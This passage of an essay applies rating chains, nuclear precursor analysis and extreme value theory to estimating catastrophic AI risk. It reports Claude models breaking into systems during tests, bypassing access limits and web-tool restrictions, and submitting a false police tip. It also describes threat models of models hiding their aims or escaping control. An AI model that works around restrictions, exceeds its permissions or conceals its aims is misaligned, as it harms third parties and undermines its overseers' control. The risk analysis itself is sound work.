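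Even so, the correction may be too small. In 1987–91, about 0.26% of Baa companies defaulted within a year. The plain chain gives 0.051%, and the version with excited states gives 0.068% for ordinary Baa companies, about a quarter of the observed rate. Because only a few companies defaulted, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 0.053% to 0.75%, and the improved estimate is just inside that range.

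### How far to trust the small numbers

Christensen and colleagues also checked the precision of such estimates by using their fitted model to simulate 500 datasets of rating histories, each with the same companies and observation periods as the real one. They re-estimated the default probabilities from each dataset and took the middle 95% of the results as a confidence set. The excited states widened the confidence sets. For A-rated companies in 1995–99, the upper end is about 12 times the lower end with the plain chain and about 50 times with excited states.

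Moody's Aaa companies supplied 189 firm-years in 1995–99 without a default, so counting alone gives a 95% upper bound of 1.57% on the default probability. The chain with excited states gives a confidence set whose upper end is 4 in 10 billion, almost 40 million times lower. Part of that difference is real information, since the chain uses hundreds of downgrades that the simple bound ignores, and the rest comes from assuming that the model is right.

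In the table, the plain estimate for Aaa companies is about 33,000 times higher for 1987–91 than for 1995–99, and the two confidence sets are far from overlapping, with or without excited states. Small changes compound along a chain. Going from Aaa to default one grade at a time takes seven steps, and if each step becomes 4.4 times rarer, the whole fall becomes about 32,000 times rarer. This is only an illustration, because companies can skip grades, and several did in the earlier period. Each confidence set covers random variation within its own five years. The calculation is based on the assumptions that companies move independently and that the rates stay constant throughout, so it leaves out the chance that the next five years will be different.

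Christensen and colleagues used their results to judge the Basel Committee's proposed minimum for banks' PD estimates, 0.03% a year, which still appears in the Committee's rules dated December 2019. They considered it conservative for the top three grades because the top of the confidence set for A-rated companies was 0.02%, even in the bad years and with excited states. The Committee has since raised the minimum to 0.05%, which is as high as the average yearly default rate of S&P's A-rated companies.

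In 2008, S&P's AA default rate was 0.38%, nearly eight times today's minimum, which makes the higher figure look sensible. The highest value in any of Christensen and colleagues' confidence sets for Aa was 0.0092%, about a fortieth of what S&P observed. The comparison isn't exact, because they studied only American companies and used a different agency's ratings, and one bad year is weak evidence about the average. But a bank can fail in one bad year, and a model that treats companies as independent leaves out shared causes like the financial crisis. A flat minimum set by a committee is crude, but it doesn't shrink by a factor of 33,000 after five quiet years.

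### Somebody has to have taken the last step

All these calculations depend on observed defaults. In 2024 alone, 97 of the 342 companies in S&P's CCC/C group defaulted. Measuring this step still takes judgement. Christensen and colleagues read through 305 recorded defaults by hand, and where Moody's had cut a company from B1 to Caa only days before it defaulted, they counted the default as coming straight from B1. But they had plenty of defaults and were deciding how to classify them.

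If we remove the single default from the twenty-company example, the rate from B to default becomes zero. The matrix exponential then gives both grades a default probability of zero over any period. More data on moves between A and B would not change this. The generator method can give a nonzero probability to a path that no company has completed, but only if at least one company has made each move along it.

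An analyst could replace the missing rate with an upper bound. If the default in the example had not happened, the companies would have spent 10.08 firm-years in B, which excludes default rates above 0.30 a year at 95% confidence. Combining this bound with the measured rate of falls from A gives a one-year default probability of about 1.3% for a company in A. The record of A alone would give an upper bound of 26%, so knowing the intermediate step helps a great deal. But the 1.3% combines a best estimate with a worst case, so its confidence level is unknown, as with a product of several bounds. It is pessimistic almost entirely because of the bound on the unobserved step from B to default.

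It also assumes that every path to default leads through B. Silicon Valley Bank was still rated BBB+ a year before it defaulted in March 2023, higher than the median defaulter's rating even seven years before default. S&P's analysts can include such sudden falls because they have records of them. If nobody has seen the final event, there are no records of shortcuts to it either, and an estimate that omits them is too low.

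A rate for the last step that was measured in one population may not apply to another. Agencies also give AAA ratings to structured finance, such as slices of the claims on a pool of loans, and S&P Global puts the five-year default rate of these AAA securities at 3.49%, ten times that of AAA companies. The problem would be worse for an AI severity ladder, which would have many incidents on its milder rungs and no catastrophe at the end, so the rate for the last step would have to come from a bound or judgement.

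## AI incidents as early steps towards catastrophe

On 24 July 2024, a reactor at the South Texas Project power station lost grid power. It shut down automatically, and its diesel generators and emergency water pumps started. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so if the backup systems had failed too, the core could have overheated and melted. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, estimates a 4 in a million chance that this event would have led to core damage.

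Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has looked for precursors like this power cut and estimated how likely each was to lead to core damage. AI has produced hundreds of reported incidents and no catastrophe, so the same approach looks promising.

### From a power cut to a probability

The analysts use an event tree, a diagram that starts with something going wrong and splits into a success branch and a failure branch at each safety system that should respond. They treat what happened as certain, give every other system its usual failure rate, and add up the probabilities of the branches that end in core damage.

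A much simplified tree for the South Texas event could have three branches, with illustrative probabilities chosen to reproduce Hunter's result. Suppose the diesel generators all fail one time in 1,000, a steam-driven pump that needs no electricity fails one time in 50, and the crew fails to restore power in time one time in five. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 4 in a million.

The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, though for sudden events the threshold is higher at some plants. The probability for a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 was 6 in a million, higher than for the South Texas event, but the fire didn't count because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million. For a lasting fault, such as a valve that may have been out of order for a year, the analysts calculate how much it raised the chance of core damage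 over that time.

To estimate the accident rate for the whole industry, they add up the probabilities p₁ to p_k of all the precursors and divide by the number of reactor-years, T:

rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k) / T.

If 100 reactor-years produced one precursor with a 1 in 100 chance of leading to an accident and two with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the estimated rate would be 0.012/100, or about one accident in 8,300 reactor-years. Most of that rate comes from the worst event. The real record is similarly lopsided. Hunter reports 74 precursors in American plants between 2015 and 2024, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk.

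### What the precursors added to the plant models

Before 1979, estimates of the risk came from models of how a plant's parts might fail. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first such model for commercial plants, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. In 1978, a review panel recommended that the NRC make more use of what had happened in operating plants. The NRC set up the precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

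*Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that the programme's analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. From these they estimated a rate of severe core damage of 2.3 in 1,000 reactor-years, or one in about 435, which is 46 times the earlier study's figure. The comparison is rough, because the earlier figure was for core melt, a narrower category than severe core damage. But American plants had already had one such accident in little more than 400 reactor-years, so the higher figure fit the record better.

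The rate estimated from precursors in 1980 and 1981 was 1.6 in 10,000, one-fourteenth of the earlier estimate but still about three times the 1975 figure. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems, extra protective features and less coupling between failures. The programme has since changed its selection criteria and models so often that Sattison warns against using its reports to infer long-term risk trends.

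Precursors can also reveal errors in a plant's risk model. *The Accident Precursors Project* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004) gives the example of a model that wrongly treats two failures as independent. If the failures tend to happen together, precursors involving both will occur more often than the model predicts. The same check would be useful to AI developers who rely on several safeguards at once.

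The NRC's first models were crude, with one set of event trees for each of the two American reactor designs and only four kinds of starting event. Sattison thinks this was adequate for an industry average, so a precursor programme for AI could begin without detailed models. But it would need good reports, which the nuclear industry had from the start. The law requires plants to report every failure of a safety function in a standard format. Inspectors work permanently at each site, and Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute."

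### What the AI incident databases contain

Stanford University's AI Index counted 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Williams and Scurrell (2026) cite these figures in *The Watchtower Imperative* and call them severe underestimates. Companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about incidents, and the laws that require reports set high thresholds.

The public databases rely heavily on news coverage, which is more likely for incidents with a victim and a well-known company. They also differ in what they count. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms, while the OECD's monitor labels events as incidents or hazards, with summaries written by AI. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD monitor, describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests, and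 attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments. Anthropic at first gave a similar explanation, but in September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. An analyst building an event tree would need to know about both causes, because fixing the test environments removes only one.

None of these counts comes with a measure of exposure, meaning how much AI was used. They rose 2.4-fold between 2023 and 2025, so the rate of incidents per use rose if use doubled but fell if it tripled. More journalists covering AI would also raise the counts, even if the systems hadn't changed. Aviation's voluntary reporting system, to which pilots send accounts of near accidents in return for limited immunity, has the same problem. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, notes that changes in the number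 of reports to it don't reliably show changes in safety.

The estimated rate of AI incidents depends on the choice of denominator, even when a company has complete logs. Anthropic found the three break-ins among about 141,000 test transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found the same four and no others as severe, a rate of one in 120 million. The smaller set is the better denominator for this danger because most transcripts in the larger set probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. Nobody knows either denominator for public incidents.

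The databases also contain few near misses, which make up nearly all of the NRC's data. Journalists rarely hear about harms that were narrowly avoided, and definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include near misses.

Severity is also hard to grade. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale on which level 4 is severe and level 5 is catastrophic. One case is a wave of sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. It reached level 3 in several categories of harm but level 4 in none, because the scale has no way to add harms across categories. Yet Gomez and colleagues also judge that millions of such images together amount to level 4 or 5, so a count of severe incidents would depend on which grading is used.

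### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed a token or a fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

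More details are public about one case. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude submitted the tip form, leaving the name and contact fields blank. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the message: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

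The tip ended up in the site's records as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it from Anthropic 81 days later. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

To treat this incident as the NRC treats a power cut at a nuclear plant, an analyst would first have to choose which accident it might have led to. If the accident is a wrongful arrest, the analyst would need three figures that the police could estimate from their own records: the share of false tips that get past the spam check, the share of anonymous tips that detectives follow up, and the share of those that lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

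A wrongful arrest is a serious harm, but this tip could not plausibly lead to an AI catastrophe. It is a possible precursor only because of what it shows about the model. Anthropic calls most of the behaviours in its report "persistence," meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This could lead to catastrophe if a more capable model did it where it could cause great damage and nobody stopped it in time. To estimate how likely that is, an analyst would need to know how often models behave this way when they have the chance, how that changes with capability, how often they have access to something dangerous, and how often safeguards catch them.

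Only the first of these has anything like a measurement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns hacking exercises run by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). The model had internet access and the usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the figure doesn't carry over to ordinary use.

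Developers can restart a model from any point in a transcript, many times over, to see how an incident might have ended, which nobody can do with a power cut at a reactor. In one of the break-ins, a research model stopped attacking once it identified its target as real. When Anthropic re-ran the incident from different points, the model went on attacking most of the time, so it may have stopped by luck. Such re-runs give a conditional probability for the model's next step, but not for how people and institutions would respond.

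### A severity ladder

Without event trees, an analyst can still sort incidents by severity and measure how often they reach the next level. The numbers in this ladder are illustrative. They cover six years, and each row includes the incidents that became more severe.

| Level | Incidents in six years | Share that reached the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: an unwanted action with no lasting harm | 6,000 | 10% |
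| Moderate: some people lose money or privacy | 600 | 10% |
| Serious: deaths, or damage in the millions of dollars | 60 | None of 60 |
| AI catastrophe: at least 1,000 deaths | 0 | |

If the 60 serious incidents are independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a given serious incident becomes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%. With ten serious incidents a year, the upper bound on the chance of at least one catastrophe next year is 39%.

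Ignoring the ladder gives the same bound on the probability of a catastrophe next year. Counting each of the six years without a catastrophe as one trial also gives 39%, because 0.05^(10/60) equals 0.05^(1/6). The number of serious incidents cancels out, since a higher count lowers the bound per incident but raises the number expected next year. Under-reporting cancels for the same reason. If the databases missed half of the serious incidents, there were really 120, which lowers the bound per incident to 2.5%, but 20 would be expected next year instead of 10.

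A lower estimate therefore has to come from an assumption about the last step:

| Assumed chance that a serious incident becomes a catastrophe | Chance of seeing none in 60 | Chance of at least one next year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 65% |
| 1% | 55% | 9.6% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.1% |

The record nearly rules out the first row, so we can't simply extend the 10% seen at lower levels to the top. It barely helps us choose among the other three rows, whose forecasts differ by a factor of 100. Setting the threshold at a million deaths would add another step with no trials.

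Data on less severe incidents help with estimating trends. If serious incidents rose by 55% next year, as reported incidents did in 2025, and the chance per incident stayed the same, the yearly bound would rise from 39% to 54%. But the databases probably record severe incidents more completely than minor ones. If they record every moderate incident but only a tenth of the minor ones, the step from minor to moderate will look ten times as likely as it is.

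Chaining rating changes has the same problem, since the chain needs some observed defaults. The NRC avoids it by measuring the remaining barriers separately. Plant operators test their diesel generators regularly, and the Waterford generator failure among the 2024 precursors happened during a 24-hour test. Engineers also know from physics what happens to an uncooled core. Nobody has a list of the barriers that remain after a serious AI incident, or a failure rate for each.

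### Catastrophes with no small versions

Some paths to catastrophe may not involve lesser incidents first. A model that hid its aims until it could succeed would cause no minor incidents beforehand, and a single person could use AI to make a biological weapon without anyone having made a smaller one. An estimate based on lesser incidents would then measure a different risk from the one people fear most. Nuclear reactors can have the same problem. The National Academy of Engineering warns that one hidden flaw can make a technology much less safe than its engineers believed, and that when a technology is new, it may be impossible to define precisely which events to report.

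The break-ins are some evidence that milder versions of a failure come first, at least for recklessness. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same faults in reports on earlier models. But its testing before release did not show how far the models would go, so the early signs indicated the kind of failure but not how severe it would be.

Gomez and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to report dangerous conditions before they cause harm. They take the idea from the World Health Organization, whose member countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Their framework similarly calls for reporting AI that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a system. Current laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights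 counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident also requires harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights.

Gomez and colleagues tried their framework on ten cases. Five qualified for escalation to international coordination, two qualified for a lower-level alert and three were discarded. One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which Gomez and colleagues classify as a near miss. A case of strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent qualified only for an alert. So even criteria designed to catch early warnings can miss some.

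Such reporting would divide the last step into parts, though it would not give a probability for that step. If developers had to report every theft of a model's weights, analysts could count the thefts and see how many led to an attack. A model that hides its aims would still not be counted until it acted.

Governments may not respond to a smaller disaster, often called a warning shot, in time to prevent a larger one, though many people expect them to. A similar failure occurred in aviation even though the reports were good. Analysts of pilots' reports noticed that aircraft following a Boeing 757 at the prescribed distance had nearly lost control in the turbulence behind it. According to Tamuz, the findings never reached the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, and the agency took no corrective action until that turbulence had contributed to several accidents.

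## Extrapolating from the size of past losses

When analysts have a figure for each loss, in dollars or deaths, instead of a few levels of severity, they can try to extrapolate beyond the largest loss on record. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gives the conditions under which this is justified. Dutch engineers have used it to decide how high to build dykes, which have to hold back floods higher than any recorded.

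### The two theorems

Suppose an engineer records the highest sea level of each year, which is the maximum of many readings. If the readings are independent draws from one distribution, the distribution of the suitably rescaled maximum can converge to only three types as the number of readings grows. The type depends on the tail of the original distribution, and a single number, the shape parameter ξ, distinguishes the three.

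| Type | Shape parameter ξ | Tail of the original distribution | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | Below 0 | Stops at a largest possible value | Uniform |
| Gumbel | 0 | Falls faster than any power of the loss | Normal, exponential, log-normal |
| Fréchet | Above 0 | Falls as a power of the loss | Pareto |

Researchers use the Gumbel type to forecast rare outputs of language models, while the literature on wars, epidemics and insurance is mostly about the Fréchet type.

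Keeping one figure a year throws away most of the data, so analysts of losses usually keep every loss above some high threshold u. A second theorem, which *Bayesian Extreme Value Theory with Hawkes-AR-Gumbel Dependence for Extreme CVaR Estimation* (2026) applies to banks' operational losses, covers this case. Whenever the maxima settle into one of the three types, the losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

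P(X > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ).

β sets the scale, in dollars or deaths. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−(x − u)/β). If ξ is positive, the probability of exceeding x falls roughly as x^(−1/ξ) far above the threshold, where 1/ξ is the tail index. Exceeding a level ten times as high is then about a tenth as likely if the tail index is 1, and about a third as likely if it is 0.5.

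The mean loss is infinite when the tail index is 1 or less. If losses are sorted into bands of $1–10 million, $10–100 million and so on, then at an index of 1, losses in each band are ten times rarer than in the band below and ten times as costly. Every band therefore adds the same amount to the mean, and there is no largest band. Each actual loss is still finite, but the average of past losses never settles, because eventually a new loss is large enough to pull it up again.

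Even a power law with a finite mean can produce values far from that mean. Clauset (2019) illustrates this in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* by supposing that American heights follow a power law with their real average of 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would then be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order would find long runs of tiny people and could easily conclude that giants do not exist.

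The analyst still has to choose the threshold. A threshold that is too low includes ordinary losses that the theorem doesn't cover, and one that is too high leaves too few losses to fit. A common method is to calculate, for many possible thresholds, how far losses above the threshold exceed it on average. For a generalized Pareto distribution with a finite mean, this average excess changes linearly with the threshold, so the analyst plots it and looks for the point where the plot becomes straight. Another method is to re-estimate the index at each threshold and look for a range where it stays the same.

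### How much depends on the tail index

For a pure power law, the analyst can divide each loss by the threshold, take the natural logarithms and average them. This average is the Hill estimate of ξ, and its reciprocal estimates the tail index. The standard error of that estimate is about the index divided by the square root of the number of losses.

Suppose a company has 36 losses above $1 million. The chance that such a loss exceeds $1 billion is 1,000 raised to the power of minus the tail index:

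| Tail index | Chance that a loss above $1 million exceeds $1 billion |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.003% |

If the estimated index is 1.0, its standard error is 0.17, and a 95% range runs from 0.67 to 1.33. The chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 1%. The company would need about 400 losses to estimate this chance to within a factor of two. The estimate also extrapolates far beyond the data, since the largest of 36 such losses would typically be about $50 million.

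Uncertainty about the tail index raises the estimate. If the three indices in the table are equally likely, the chance is 0.3%, three times the figure for the middle index, because the heaviest tail accounts for most of the average.

### Wars

Clauset analyses 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The largest, the Second World War, had 16.6 million. A power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths, with a tail index of 0.53 and a standard error of 0.07. (Clauset reports 1.53 because he gives the exponent for the probability of a war of exactly a given size, which is one higher than the exponent for the probability of exceeding that size.) A new war began every 1.91 years on average. If this rate and the distribution of war sizes stay the same, there is a 43% chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any 100 years.

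That figure depends on the risk having stayed constant since 1823, which many people doubt because there have been so few large wars since 1945. From 1940 to 2003, a war with at least 26,625 deaths began every 12.8 years on average, compared with every 6.2 years before that. But when Clauset simulated histories in which the risk never changed, 62% of them had a stretch at least that long with as few large wars. The post-war pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years to be statistically distinguishable from chance. A blog post from the University of Oslo uses the same data and reaches partly different conclusions, so people can still dispute whether the risk has fallen, even with a good two-century record.

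Extrapolated further, the same model gives a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, and a 5% chance of one within 400 years. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset warns against treating this as a prediction. If the model had held throughout human history, such a war would probably have happened already, so the risk must have changed at some point.

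Published estimates of the tail index also vary widely. *How bad could a war get* reviews six papers and a book whose indices for war deaths run from 0.35 to 0.74. For a war that has reached Clauset's threshold of 7,061 deaths, an index of 0.35 implies about a 1 in 130 chance of reaching eight billion deaths, and an index of 0.74 implies about 1 in 30,000. The book, by political scientist Bear Braumoeller, implies about a 1.2% chance of a war that large by 2100. Only two of the seven analyses checked whether other distributions fit the data, and both found some that did.

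There are also reasons to expect the tail to bend downwards. A war would be unlikely to continue after killing 90% of the population. Public pressure to stop may grow as a war draws in more people, and the logistics may become unmanageable. *How bad could a war get* finds the last two arguments not fully convincing, and points out that nuclear and biological weapons have removed a technological limit that probably held in the nineteenth century. The data don't show any of these effects, because no war has come close to killing 90% of the population.

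Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, call their own extrapolation "naive." They use a tail index of 0.5 for terrorist attacks with biological or chemical weapons, which gives an attack a 0.0014% chance of killing more than five billion people. Assuming one attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths lead to extinction, they get an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million. For wars they use a tail index of 0.41 and conclude that 0.01% would kill more than five billion people. The war calculation starts the power law at a single death. If it starts at 1,000 deaths, the minimum in Clauset's dataset, the share is 17 times higher.

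Attacks within a conflict have a much thinner tail than whole wars. *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars* finds exponents near 2.5 for single violent events, which corresponds to a tail index of about 1.5. Its forecasts of how often events of various sizes would occur did well on data not used in the fit. This is good evidence for extrapolating in a field with many events of the same kind, though the attacks killed dozens of people, not millions.

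### Epidemics and the infinite mean

The tail indices for wars are all below 1, which implies an infinite mean. The true mean must be finite, because a war can't kill more people than are alive. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) deal with the same problem for 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, each with more than 1,000 deaths. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million.

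Before fitting the tail, Cirillo and Taleb transform the death tolls so that the world's population, 7.7 billion, moves to infinity:

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

Y is the death toll, H is the population and L is the smallest toll that counts. The transformation hardly changes the tolls on record, raising the Black Death's 137.5 million deaths to about 139 million, but it would raise a toll of six billion to about 11.6 billion. The transformed data have no upper limit, so Cirillo and Taleb can fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the 25 epidemics above about 200,000 deaths and convert the result back.

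They estimate ξ at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, so the tail index is about 0.6. After the conversion, the mean is finite, and they estimate it at 7 million deaths per epidemic. The average in the record is lower, at 4.9 million, because a short record usually misses the rarest and worst events. They also re-ran the fit 10,000 times with random errors of up to 20% in every death toll, and another 10,000 times with up to seven epidemics removed. The estimate of ξ stayed above 1 every time.

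The probabilities are still imprecise. The fit implies that an epidemic with more than 200,000 deaths has about a 1.1% chance of killing more than a billion people. Moving ξ down or up by one standard error, with the scale unchanged, changes that estimate to 0.2% or 2.9%.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, shows that a log-normal distribution, whose mean is finite, fits the same 72 epidemics. He also ran Cirillo and Taleb's diagnostics on data simulated from that log-normal, and the results looked just like those from the real data. The estimated tail index keeps rising with the threshold, as expected for a log-normal but not for a power law. A power law does about as well only for the 21 largest epidemics. Corral concludes that the data may be compatible with a power-law tail but don't establish one.

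The dispute has only a modest effect on the probability of a particular disaster. If an epidemic kills more than 1,000 people, the chance that it kills more than a billion is about 0.25% under Corral's log-normal and about 0.38% under Cirillo and Taleb's fit. The log-normal's finite mean isn't reassuring either, because it is about 25 million deaths if nothing caps the death toll, more than three times Cirillo and Taleb's figure for the mean.

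An infinite mean matters more to someone who has to price or share the risk. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) warn that many standard results fail or even reverse when the mean is infinite, and they advise great caution wherever an infinite mean can't be ruled out. Insurers normally reduce risk by pooling it. But according to *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (2026), when independent Pareto losses have an infinite mean, members who share them equally can each face a higher chance of a large loss than if they had kept their own. Some insurers may face losses like these. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) cites data on marine liability claims with ξ between 0.8 and 1.1, a range that includes both finite and infinite means. A cap on losses makes the mean finite, but a cap far above any recorded loss gives little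 protection to an insurer with modest reserves.

### Catastrophes of every kind

Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* pools wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and measures each by the share of the world's population it killed. It counts 51 events since 1500 that killed at least 0.1%. Eleven of them killed at least 1% in less than a decade, so such events occurred at a rate of about 2% a year.

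Among these faster and larger events, the probability falls roughly as 1/severity (a tail index of 1), so a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity should be ten times rarer than one that kills 1%. The probability of the 10% catastrophe is then 0.2% a year, or about 5% in 25 years. Steinhardt's list has only 17 events of the larger kind, even counting those before 1500, so the standard error of the index is about 0.24. Changing the index by one standard error in either direction gives a 25-year probability of about 3% or 9%.

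Steinhardt finds fewer events below 1% of the population than this pattern predicts. He suggests that historians may have missed some of the smaller ones, or that the true distribution may be log-normal. The rate may also have changed, since nine famines large enough for his list occurred in the first half of the twentieth century and only one in the second.

The 5% does not include a specific allowance for AI. All 17 of the larger catastrophes were wars, famines or epidemics, and no new technology has directly caused one. Steinhardt thinks this should lower our estimate for AI, but he also thinks AI resembles those causes more than most technologies do. AI systems can copy themselves, as pathogens do, and might learn to coordinate and seek power, as armies do. He therefore adds 10 percentage points for AI, for a total of 15%. Two-thirds of that total is his personal judgement rather than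 an extrapolation from historical data.

### The tail of AI losses

For AI itself, analysts have some data on how often incidents happen but very little on how much they cost. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) examines both, and comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance. The company built an index of incidents from public reports, lawsuits and AI developers' own counts of misuse, and an index of use from user numbers, messages, computation and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period.

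This provides the measure of exposure that incident databases lack. The fall also appeared in 44 of the 45 versions of the analysis that left out one or two sources. But there are only three yearly figures, and the incident index mixes actual harms with blocked attempts and unproven allegations. Trout and colleagues call the data too noisy and short to support strong conclusions.

They also think the largest losses are growing. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements by its AI search feature, which had allegedly cost the solar company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since brought wrongful-death suits that could each settle for millions or tens of millions.

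More incidents produce a larger maximum loss even if the tail stays the same, so a growing maximum doesn't by itself mean a heavier tail. Four times as many incidents should make the largest loss about four times as large if the tail index is 1, and about seven times as large if it is 0.7. The rise from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is much greater than either. But Trout and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, and there are too few of them to estimate a tail index.

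The losses may also share a cause. Three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could cause losses for thousands of businesses at once. An analyst should treat these losses as one huge loss instead of thousands of small ones. Trout and colleagues warn that with a heavy enough tail, selling more policies would increase an insurer's exposure to catastrophe faster than its premium income.

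*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models an AI system that stays safe while some quantity, such as its computing power or the intensity of attacks on it, remains below a critical value, and jumps to a harmful state once the quantity passes that value. If the chance of passing the critical value equalled the chance of an enormous loss, developers could monitor the quantity, and analysts could estimate the tail without waiting for losses.

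The chance of crossing the critical value equals the chance of a catastrophe only if every crossing, however slight, causes a loss large enough to count as one. In Perrier's main example, the harm grows with the square root of the distance past the critical value. A slight crossing then causes a small loss, and an enormous loss occurs only when the quantity goes far past the critical value, so the tail of the losses depends on how often it goes that far.

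Perrier's theorem instead assumes that losses grow without limit as the quantity approaches the critical value from above. This can produce a power law even if the quantity rarely takes extreme values. Suppose the loss is proportional to one divided by the distance past the critical value. A loss ten times as large requires landing ten times as close, which is about ten times less likely, so the tail index is 1. Only values just above the critical value cause the largest losses, and most crossings cause smaller ones, so the chance of a crossing is at best an upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe. Perrier also does not specify which quantity would play this role in a real AI system.

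### When the largest events have their own causes

All these extrapolations assume that losses larger than any on record would come from the same process as the recorded ones. The theorems can't guarantee this, because they describe what happens as the threshold rises within one distribution. An analyst needs other reasons to believe that the next catastrophe will come from that distribution.

There is some evidence that small and large wars come from the same process. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines how annual battle deaths changed within wars from 1946 to 2008. Deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold from one year to the next as to fall tenfold. A simple model that multiplies each year's deaths by a random factor drawn from these data reproduces the sizes of civil wars, from the smallest to the largest. When the model assumes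 more intense fighting, it also closely matches the sizes of wars between states over the past 200 years. Without escalation, it doesn't produce large enough wars. So a huge war may be an ordinary war that escalated several years running, with no special cause.

The same study found that civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, which limits their size, while wars between states don't show this tendency. An analyst with data only on small wars of both kinds could not have known that their tails would differ.

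The physicist Didier Sornette argues that in many systems the very largest events have causes of their own, and calls them "dragon kings." One of his examples is Paris, which is much bigger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest, because it was the country's political centre. Extrapolating from the other cities would have made a city that size look nearly impossible. Sornette thinks such events may still be predictable. If they have a separate mechanism, it may give warning signs that ordinary events don't, but analysts have to study that mechanism directly.

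The objection is stronger for AI than for wars. Recorded AI losses come from events such as chatbots making false statements and a coding agent deleting a company's database. The catastrophes people fear most, such as an engineered pandemic or a system escaping human control, would probably have different causes. Thousands more losses like those already recorded would make the estimate of the tail index more precise but add little information about these catastrophes.

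Extrapolation is easier to defend for a failure at a major AI provider, because outages already come in many sizes and large ones spread in much the same way as small ones. Trout and colleagues compare such a failure to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. They expect private insurers to offer limited coverage for AI losses up to about $50 billion and almost none beyond that.

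## Forecasting rare AI behaviours from tests

A developer can put the same question to a language model a million times and count the unacceptable answers, which is not possible with events such as wars. For this kind of AI risk, analysts can generate as much data as their budget allows.

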